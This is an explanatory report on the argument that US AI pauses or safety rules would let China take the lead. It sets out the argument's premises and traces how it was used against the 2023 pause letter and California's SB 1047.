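# The "China will win" argument against AI pauses and domestic safety regulation

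## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

American companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their closest rivals are Chinese. Since 2023, opponents of American proposals to slow or regulate AI development have repeatedly argued that a pause, or time spent on safety rules, would let Chinese developers overtake American ones. This report calls that claim the China argument. Sheehan (2026), a critic of the argument, writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that competition with China is the constant refrain of those who oppose AI regulation, and summarizes their claim as "if we regulate AI here, we'll fall behind China."

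The dispute is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Opponents of regulation use the argument against several different measures. A pause halts the training of models above a stated capability or size, for a fixed or open-ended period. A 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it, for instance by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up this idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on their risks to keep up. State frontier laws, such as California's SB 53, place safety, disclosure or audit duties on the developers of frontier models.

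The same argument is used to justify preemption, which is federal action that overrides or bars state laws on the same matter. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) quotes Google asking the federal government to preempt state laws affecting frontier models, and OpenAI warning that a "patchwork" of state rules could undermine America's leadership.

### The strongest version

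A good version of the argument has to explain why a short delay would matter. Prasad and Welch offered an explanation in *AI Race*, when GPT-4 was the leading model and the pause letter was news. They distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A marathon is definite because it has a finish line and a permanent result, so it doesn't matter who led at the halfway point. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War was indefinite. Either side could always build more ships, so neither could win permanently, but whichever fell behind was vulnerable until it caught up.

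They consider AI a race of the second type. They also describe "temporal claustrophobia", the now-or-never pressure on leaders who expect their position to worsen. If China briefly drew level with the United States and its leaders did not expect this to last, they might think they had only a short time to act against Taiwan, so a temporary loss of the US lead could have permanent consequences.

The argument also depends on what China would do with a lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives one of the fullest accounts, though not as a case against safety rules. It starts from the observation that authoritarian rule has always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. On the military side, Anthropic asks what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find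 software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. The Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to the model and could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure.

The argument gets from these premises to a case against restraint by claiming that restraint would be futile. If Chinese developers build the same systems anyway, the world will face their dangers even if American developers slow down. A slowdown would only change who faces them first, perhaps for the worse, since Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore care a great deal about AI risk and still oppose an American pause.

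### Four premises

Anyone who uses the argument against a particular measure relies on four claims:

1. The measure would slow US developers appreciably.
2. China would not slow with them.
3. The US lead is small enough for the lost time to matter.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the measure prevents.

Simple arithmetic shows how the first three fit together. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *d* the delay a measure causes for American developers, and *c* the delay it causes, directly or indirectly, for Chinese ones. The lead afterwards is *L* − *d* + *c*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead is eight months and American developers stop for six. The lead falls to two months if Chinese developers continue at full speed, or to six if the American stop also delays them by four months.

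There are two separate ways *c* could be more than zero. Beijing could choose to slow down, under a treaty or for its own reasons. Or Chinese developers could slow down without choosing to, because they learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. People usually assume neither would happen. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls it a common intuition that China would continue at roughly the same rate until it took the lead. To support the claim that Beijing would not choose to slow down, defenders can cite Chinese officials and advisers. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered American calls for a slowdown by saying "Development is paramount."

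Comparing the harms also requires probabilities. Suppose a measure raises the chance of a Chinese lead by *p*, and such a lead would do harm *V*. Suppose the measure also lowers the chance of some AI disaster by *q*, and the disaster would do harm *H*. Leaving other costs and benefits aside, the argument succeeds when *pV* is greater than *qH*. The delay, China's response and the size of the lead all affect *p*. If *p* is zero, the argument fails however large *V* is. A small *p* may be enough if the measure prevents almost no harm.

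Much of the political rhetoric concerns *V* alone. Vice President Vance warned of ending up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." after an American pause, according to a partly paraphrased account in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter".

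Other writers divide the argument differently. *Regulate or Compete?*, published by Navigating AI Risks in 2023, reduced it to two variables, the effect of regulation on innovation and the prospects of the American lead. Abiri finds three assumptions: that governance hinders developers enough to matter in the race, that a burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment destroys. Some defenders don't need the lead to last. If Prasad and Welch are right about indefinite races, even a lead that must be won again every year is worth protecting. Abiri also describes the doctrine as the claim that a month of speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk from near-term oversight, but a defender arguing against one bill need only claim that the speed is worth more than the reduction that bill would achieve.

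The column in The New Indian Express describes a more formal version of the argument, a game-theoretic model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players race, and the outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up, which is what proponents of the China argument predict. As the column describes it, though, players either pause or race, so the model does not easily cover a law that slows a developer by a week or two.

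### Compute, models and applications

"The lead" can refer to different things. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post, divides the competition into three layers, which makes it easier to see what a given measure would affect.

The bottom layer is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from advanced chips in data centres. The United States tries to protect its advantage with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

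Developers use compute to produce the middle layer, the models themselves. Comparisons at this layer often use the capability lag, the time between a US model reaching a level of performance and the first Chinese model reaching it. Advances at this layer also spread easily. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Arbel and Tokson note that the Chinese company DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Advances also spread through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk prefers the wider term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. It covers all the ways a follower saves time and money by trailing a leader, including distillation, published methods and training data that gets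 cheaper after a few months. Because of drafting, an American slowdown might also slow Chinese developers, even if the Chinese government did not choose to slow them.

The top layer is applications, meaning what businesses, hospitals, factories and armies do with the models. Astral Codex Ten says China is most likely to dominate this layer because of its strength in manufacturing and its government's ability to override objections. On this view, a country with somewhat weaker models could still win by adopting them faster. Anthropic similarly ranks the intelligence of the models first, but treats domestic adoption and global distribution as separate fronts and allows that a Chinese advantage in these could outweigh weaker models.

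### The same argument against four measures

The argument's strength depends on which policy it targets. A disclosure law such as SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and report certain dangers. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety laws under discussion in 2025, with the likely next round of demands, would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of a training run. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times bigger than China's best, under these laws it could train one about 9.8 times bigger. On those figures, the argument fails at its first premise, however bad a Chinese lead would be.

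The blog post reaches the opposite view of Colorado's AI Act of 2024. As enacted, that law required institutions that use AI to make decisions about people to assess their systems for discrimination every year, notify those affected and offer an appeal. Many schools, clinics and small firms would have to comply, and some might give up on AI. If China's best chance lies in applications, the law slows the US where delay matters most. The first premise would need rewording to cover this case, because the law slows users of AI more than developers, and the lag in months between models does not measure what the country would lose.

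The first and third premises are easiest to defend when the proposal is an indefinite pause by the United States alone. The delay grows every month, so it will use up any lead unless Chinese developers lose time at nearly the same rate. The dispute is then about China's response and the comparison of harms, where advocates of a pause also claim their largest benefit. Astral Codex Ten points out that most of these advocates want a mutual pause instead. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, wants a treaty that China signs too. If the proposal is a treaty, the claim that China would not slow down becomes a claim that it would refuse to sign or would cheat. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures argues that AI treaties are unenforceable because nobody can verify compliance in the way that inspectors can with nuclear weapons.

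The size of the lead matters most with a six-month pause. In the worst case, where China doesn't slow down at all, such a pause would shrink an eight-month lead to two months and erase a four-month lead. A defender of the argument who thinks the lead is eight months can still object that two months is too small a margin, or that a pause would be hard to end on schedule. Both objections are reasonable, but each needs its own evidence.

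Defenders also argue that the burdens of disclosure laws should be added up. A technology lobbyist whom Arbel and Tokson quote complained that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." This complaint is about the combined burden of many laws, so an estimate for one law does not refute it. Astral Codex Ten accepts that if its figure were ten times too low, and there were ten such burdens, the total might change the outcome of a close race.

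### Support in both parties, and the separate case for spending

Few arguments about AI appeal as strongly to both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties again supported keeping the American lead.

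Part of the explanation is that people can share the goal and still disagree about regulation. Abiri observes that Republicans use it to warn against overreach, while Democrats say that well-designed guardrails can strengthen American leadership. He also suggests that once legislators treat AI leadership as a matter of national survival, leniency starts to look like the only patriotic choice. In October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, rejected a moratorium because "China’s not going to stop", and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, agreed that slowing down was not an option. Both then supported requiring developers to keep a "kill switch" for dangerous systems, so they evidently did not think this would slow American developers enough to matter.

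The claim that the United States should spend more on AI often accompanies the China argument and is another source of agreement. Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race, but accept that policymakers may see chip design, advanced lithography, data centres and power generation as the path to a sustainable lead. Supporting these is industrial policy, and has no bearing on whether developers should test their models or publish the results. A Khosla Ventures essay combines the two issues, calling for more foreign talent, strong export controls, more safety research and no aggressive regulation of AI. Only the last of these depends on the four premises. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, partly because it thinks a close race could make governments reluctant to regulate.

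## How was the argument used against the 2023 pause letter?

Americans cited China as a reason to spend more on AI before they cited it as a reason to leave AI unregulated. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing back to 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS then sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that presented the new contest as at least as important as the space race.

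In 2023, according to much later reporting by *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people at almost any cognitive task. Altman reportedly said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* recounts that when officials pressed him for a source, he answered "I've heard things", and that an official who looked into the claim concluded it was a sales pitch. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program. These accounts all rely on the *New Yorker* article, so they don't confirm one another.

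Altman wanted funding, whereas Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wanted Congress to hold back. He testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. Transformer reports that he told senators that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who worked under different rules. He was already using the China argument against privacy law. Navigating AI Risks found the same worry in the debates over privacy rules and over breaking up the largest technology companies.

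By 2019 Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI at Oxford, was already arguing that people exaggerated China's strength in the field (Vanian, 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). But in 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. A government could do all of this and still regulate AI developers strictly. But Schmidt also said that year that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation", and in 2023 he made the same point against a pause.

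### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its open letter at the end of March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others signed it. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked laboratories and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety protocols that would ensure any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

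The proposal was narrower than many critics assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and companies could keep selling their existing systems. The pause could, for example, apply to training runs above a certain computing threshold. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that at most four organizations in the world could train anything beyond GPT-4 within six months.

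The letter does not mention any country. The signatories wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", so a Chinese laboratory near the frontier would have had to stop too. They did not explain how to get one to agree. If companies did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but the US government could impose one only on developers within its reach. Opponents therefore had reason to ask what would happen if only American developers stopped, although the letter had not proposed this.

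### Objections that named China

Some critics raised the question of China within a day of the letter's release. The technology investor Daniel Petre imagined OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all stopping and asked, "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop? Or the Russians?" Daniel Castro directed the Center for Data Innovation, part of an industry-funded think tank. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, he said the United States should keep advancing "rather than hitting pause on the technology, and allowing China to gain an advantage". A Microsoft executive had made the same case to a Vox reporter and compared the competition with the Cold War. All three assumed that China would not slow down, which is the second of the argument's four premises.

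Schmidt's version is the best known, partly because he agreed with so much of the letter. He told the Australian Financial Review in April that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China". *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he also said in the interview that concerns about AI might be understated, that large models showed behavior nobody understood, and that companies could end up in a "race to the bottom", releasing products without knowing what they were doing. He wanted the industry to meet as soon as possible and agree on guardrails, because too few people in government understood the technology. The letter called on laboratories to use the pause for much the same purpose.

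Schmidt considered the danger serious, so he needed to show that China's gain from a pause would outweigh the added safety, but he gave no estimate of either. The news from China that spring did not suggest a close race. Baidu had launched Ernie Bot, a rival to ChatGPT, in March, and investors were so disappointed that the company lost $3 billion in market value, though Baidu later improved the product.

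The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reached Schmidt's conclusion from nearly the opposite view of the risks. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, is mostly an attack on the fears behind the letter. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people "a profound category error", since AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He describes the wider alarm as a moral panic in which sincere reformers give cover to people who profit from restrictions. He turns to a risk he considers real only near the end, where he calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He writes that the Chinese Communist Party is also developing AI and means to spread it abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok.

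Andreessen puts the chance of an AI disaster close to zero, so even a slight risk of a Chinese lead is enough for him to reject a pause, and he doesn't need to show that the American lead is small. His conclusion depends much more on dismissing the other dangers than on anything about China. He therefore wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarizes his plan as aggressive development without government interference, no barriers to open-source AI, and global dominance for Western AI as the ultimate goal.

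### Objections that had nothing to do with China

Most criticism of the letter was not about China. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, sorted the early objections into five kinds, only one of which concerned China. The linguist Emily Bender called the letter "unhinged A.I. hype" that helped companies sell their products. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan complained that it focused on speculative threats and did nothing about misinformation, security holes or the unpaid use of artists' work. Tim Hwang, who ran a regulatory-data company, thought it impractical to tell an entire industry to stop making money. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that it would be "awful innovation policy" for them to halt a technology they didn't understand.

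Thezvi, who supported the letter, collected several more objections. One was the fear of a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep accumulating while developers stop large training runs, so the first run after the pause could produce a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Others thought the proposal was too weak, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who declined to sign because he considered six months far too short.

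These objections would apply even if the United States had no rival. Some of them, if true, would also weaken the China argument. If Bender was right that the letter exaggerated what the models could do, a temporary Chinese lead in building them would matter less. If Ng was right that laboratories would never stop voluntarily, a letter addressed mainly to laboratories was unlikely to make the United States lose its lead. Critics still often used several of these arguments together. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom thezvi calls the de facto leader of the opposition, combined a warning about losing to China with doubts about government competence and attacks on the signatories' judgment.

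### The replies

The institute had expected the question and answered that "a six-month pause is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and that nobody wins by building powerful systems that may be uncontrollable. The first point contradicts the third premise, that the lead was small enough for the lost time to matter, but the institute gave no figure for the lead. The second will persuade only those who already share the institute's fears.

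Thezvi gave a reason to think the real delay would be shorter than six months. During a pause, OpenAI and Google could still collect data, refine their methods and improve their existing models, and they could use the idle compute for GPT-4. The next model would then benefit from almost six months of extra preparation. In the notation used earlier, a six-month halt in training would make *d* much smaller than six. Thezvi added that "the lead wasn't worth much" if so short a pause would cut into it.

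The weak point in both replies is the length of the pause. The letter said "at least" six months, and the institute admitted that the governance work it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer". Cowen objected that temporary government programs tend to become permanent. Thezvi answered that the pause would be a voluntary agreement among laboratories. That is true of the main proposal but not of the moratorium the letter named as a fallback. An opponent could reasonably accept that a six-month pause was harmless and still worry about an eighteen-month one.

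Robert Wright questioned whether speed was an advantage in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*. He first pointed to China's own caution, citing a column by Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* on draft Chinese AI rules that were much stricter than anything under consideration in the United States or Europe. Wright conceded that Beijing might be tightening its control over AI research without meaning to slow it, and that the insecurity behind this could also lead it to push harder in government laboratories. But he thought central control would tend to slow progress anyway.

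Wright then argued that "Because China" is also a reason to pause. He considered a Chinese invasion extremely unlikely, and an attempt to strangle the American economy not very plausible. He found it easier to imagine the United States losing because its own society broke down, as partisan bots flooded social media and rapid automation put people out of work, while China held back and watched. On this view, hasty deployment can cause the defeat it was supposed to prevent, so some of the harm from losing to China should count as a risk of not pausing. Wright gave no evidence of how likely this scenario is. It also depends on China staying cautious, because Chinese developers who followed a few months behind would cause the same problems in China.

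The most detailed reply was about the state of Chinese AI. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) agreed that crippling the American industry while Chinese companies flourished would hurt American interests, but denied that this was about to happen. Chinese researchers had told them that China's large language models, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. A six-month pause would reduce a two-year lead to eighteen months even if China did not slow down.

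They also expected China to slow down if the leaders did, because Chinese laboratories relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad. This was an early version of the point about drafting. The laboratories depended on foreign hardware too. Among the Chinese language models the authors examined, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made ones. Celebrated Chinese systems had also turned out to be weaker than the headlines suggested. *Forbes* had marveled at WuDao 2.0, a 2021 system with ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that determine how a model processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but WuDao 2.0 combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count.

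Chinese developers also faced political constraints that American developers did not. Rules in force since January 2023 required them to "dispel rumors" that users spread with their products, and draft rules from April would have required them to verify the truth of their training data. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models could not count to ten, because that would mean saying eight and nine, and censors are sensitive about 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. The authors compared American anxiety to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when officials based policy on estimates of Soviet strength that proved false.

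The chip count is the most reliable part of this evidence. The estimate of the lag came from private conversations and applied only to mid-2023. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), judges that China has since largely caught up, despite having more burdensome regulation than any other country. Toner, Xiao and Ding had acknowledged that Chinese AI might "turn a corner". Their article is a good answer to someone who opposed a six-month pause in 2023, but it doesn't establish how a pause today would affect competition with China.

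### The theme in the Senate

Andreessen believed the argument worked on officials. In July 2023 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the "exact same person" in Washington would at first want to damage technology companies, but would want American companies to succeed once China came up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). This is weak evidence because Andreessen was describing his own lobbying, but senators did raise the same theme in public.

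Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped their statements into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with the nation's values and interests. She calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

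William Dally of Nvidia urged senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was insisting on AI that reinforced the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthened open societies. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman said one peril of regulation was that it could slow American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress." In the same series of hearings, Rijul Gupta, who ran a company called DeepMedia, cited China as an example of regulation that went too far and warned senators against copying its "state-driven" approach.

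Leach presents representative passages without counting how often each theme occurred, and her study cannot show that any senator changed position because of China. Coons's remark isn't an argument against regulation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, raised a different objection to the pause. He said of the experts who wanted one, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. Two of the letter's signatories, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at that hearing.

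### No laboratory paused

Blumenthal was right. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". Anthony Aguirre, who had organized the letter, now talked about slowing development and hoped for progress at a British summit on AI safety, where he thought it "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role. He also cited China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow the release of AI when they want to. Reid Hoffman, a cofounder of Inflection AI, said the authors had damaged their credibility with developers by "virtue signaling".

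About a year later, people were still using the letter to contrast American hesitation with Chinese resolve, although American developers had not stopped work in the meantime. Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, recalled that activists had been calling for a moratorium while China was "paving the way toward an AI-dominated future". He cited a forecast that China's spending on generative AI would rise from 4.6 percent of global AI investment in 2022 to 33 percent within five years.

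Schmidt's prediction was therefore never tested, and neither was the institute's assurance that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. China narrowed the gap in the following years without an American pause. That history doesn't show how much faster the gap would have closed if American laboratories had stopped, or whether Chinese developers would have slowed down with fewer new American models to learn from. Researchers who have since tried to estimate these effects have had to rely on simulations or other modeling.

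## How was the argument used against California's SB 1047?

Senate Bill 1047, introduced in California by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, would have required the developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take precautions. The pause letter had asked laboratories to stop work voluntarily. The bill would have been binding, but it would not have stopped anyone from training a model. Opponents still argued that it would give China the lead in AI.

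### What the bill required

The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold adapted from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure and mass casualties. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) adds that property damage above $500 million also counted.

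*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes what the final version of SB 1047 would have required. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, publish it in redacted form and review it every year. Before using or releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm and put safeguards in place. They would also have had to be able to shut down any model they controlled and to hire an outside auditor every year. Other provisions would have protected whistleblowers and set up planning for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

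Wiener amended the bill heavily in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. The table compares the July text with the version the legislature passed. Fine-tuning, in the last row, means training an existing model further to adapt it.

| | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid that risk |
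| Lying to the state | Perjury, a crime | A civil penalty |
| Lawsuits by the attorney general | Possible for negligent safety practices alone | Mostly possible only after harm, though the attorney general could still seek to stop a dangerous activity |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board, with the attorney general as enforcer |
| Fine-tuned versions of covered models | Covered from 3×10²⁵ operations, at any cost | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million |

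The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general seek penalties of 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, those penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Neither version of the bill required developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Any delay would have come from testing, audits, legal work and any extra caution caused by fear of lawsuits. To establish the first premise of the China argument, opponents had to show that these would cause an appreciable delay.

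### Andreessen Horowitz's campaign

Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), launched a website, stopsb1047.com, where it claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the site also had a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives.

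The firm was more careful in its August 2 letter to Wiener. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would weaken America's position as the global leader in technology. It said Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the most advanced American models, so this was the worst time to introduce "unproven and arbitrary burdens". Eight pages later, it warned that California could lose developers to other states and countries, "including China". The rest of the 14-page letter is about other matters, and none of its seven headed objections concerns China.

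The first passage cites a *New York Times* article from the previous week to support the third premise, that the American lead is small. The firm gave many reasons to think the bill would be burdensome but never estimated how many weeks or months a frontier developer would lose.

The warning about lost developers is weaker. As evidence, the firm cited Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built major facilities in states such as Texas and North Carolina. It also cited Apple and Meta, which were withholding some AI products from the European Union. None of these companies had moved to China, and a developer that moves to another state is still American. The firm also argued that California could not regulate conduct outside its borders, so developers could escape the bill by leaving the state. If so, the bill threatened California's economy much more than the US lead in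 AI.

Wiener argued that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. This is a good answer to the threat that companies would leave the state. But it also means that the burden would have fallen on practically every leading American developer, which makes the size of that burden more important.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) cited competition with China as a reason to regulate AI at the federal level instead of the state level. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on August 21 that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage "against countries like China", the letter's only mention of China. Kwon mainly argued that the dangers the bill addressed, such as biological and nuclear weapons, are matters of national security that federal agencies have the expertise to handle.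 He wrote that states competing for the same few experts would leave everyone less protected. He also objected to a "patchwork" of state laws and predicted that engineers would leave California.

Kwon supported SB 1047's aim of safe development and did not claim that safety rules as such would help China. OpenAI had also endorsed a bill in Congress to give the federal AI Safety Institute a firmer legal basis. His version of the argument therefore also assumes that Congress would act if California held back. Otherwise the choice was between California's rules and no binding rules, and there would be no federal framework to protect the American lead. The point about expertise may be a good reason to prefer federal regulation, but it does not depend on competition with China.

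### Did House Democrats mention China?

Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7. Her letter mentions "U.S. competitiveness in AI" but not China (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She objected mainly that the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal requirements, that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, and that it neglected existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.

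On August 15, Lofgren and seven colleagues urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They repeated her points about immature science and neglected harms, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and said she wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). None of the remarks the article quotes concern China.

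Two of the House members, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), did raise the subject a few days later, in an August 19 letter to the speaker of the California Assembly. They wrote that the United States led China in AI but that the lead was "by no means guaranteed", and they asked legislators to take great care not to damage American innovation. These remarks came near the end of the letter, which dealt mostly with testing, open models and the dominance of large companies. They did not say how big the lead was or how much the bill would reduce it.

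Both had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but they wanted the state to defer to the federal government on AI. They thought the national interest was too large, partly because only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. Their letter allows for an agreement that includes China, which most versions of the argument rule out.

### The replies

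Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new board but objected to state officials enforcing the rules, not to what the rules required. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but said he doubted it would. He added that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. Kohler notes that Wiener would have welcomed a strong federal law that preempted his own.

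On national security, Wiener pointed to his endorsers. Payment Expert (2024) names John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense. Their support makes it hard to claim that taking national security seriously means opposing such a bill, but it doesn't show how much time American developers would have lost.

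Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored the bill, replied to Pelosi and the eight House members who had written to Newsom. Its reply, Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, does not mention China either, but one of its points bears directly on the first premise. Lofgren and her colleagues had suggested that nobody yet knew how to carry out the required tests. Gandhi answered that many leading laboratories had already promised the White House to test their models and reduce the risks they found. Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz the same thing.

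OpenAI's letter supports this reply. Kwon wrote that the voluntary commitments had "reinforced our existing practices". If OpenAI was already doing the tests, a legal duty to do them would have taken little extra time. But the audits and the liability would have been new, and a company may move more slowly when a mistake can lead to a lawsuit. Gandhi referred to a "relatively low" estimated cost of compliance, but neither side estimated the delay in the published exchange.

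Wiener responded to predictions of an exodus from California by saying that technology companies had predicted the same over the state's 2018 privacy law and had stayed. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that he called the prediction a "tired argument".

### Open models, start-ups and misuse

Of the other objections, the one about open-weight models had the clearest connection with China. Small companies can use advanced models because larger companies such as Meta release them. Lofgren argued that developers would stop releasing them if the law held them responsible for what other people did with them. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from overseas, probably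 from China, would overtake American ones within a year.

Stoica's argument is better than the slogan on the website because he named a mechanism and a date. It doesn't require American laboratories to slow down. If they kept their models closed, businesses around the world would build on Chinese models instead. But three of the six best open models on the ranking he cited, which he had helped devise, were already Chinese, even though no such law was in force. The bill never became law, so any Chinese lead in open models since then must have other causes.

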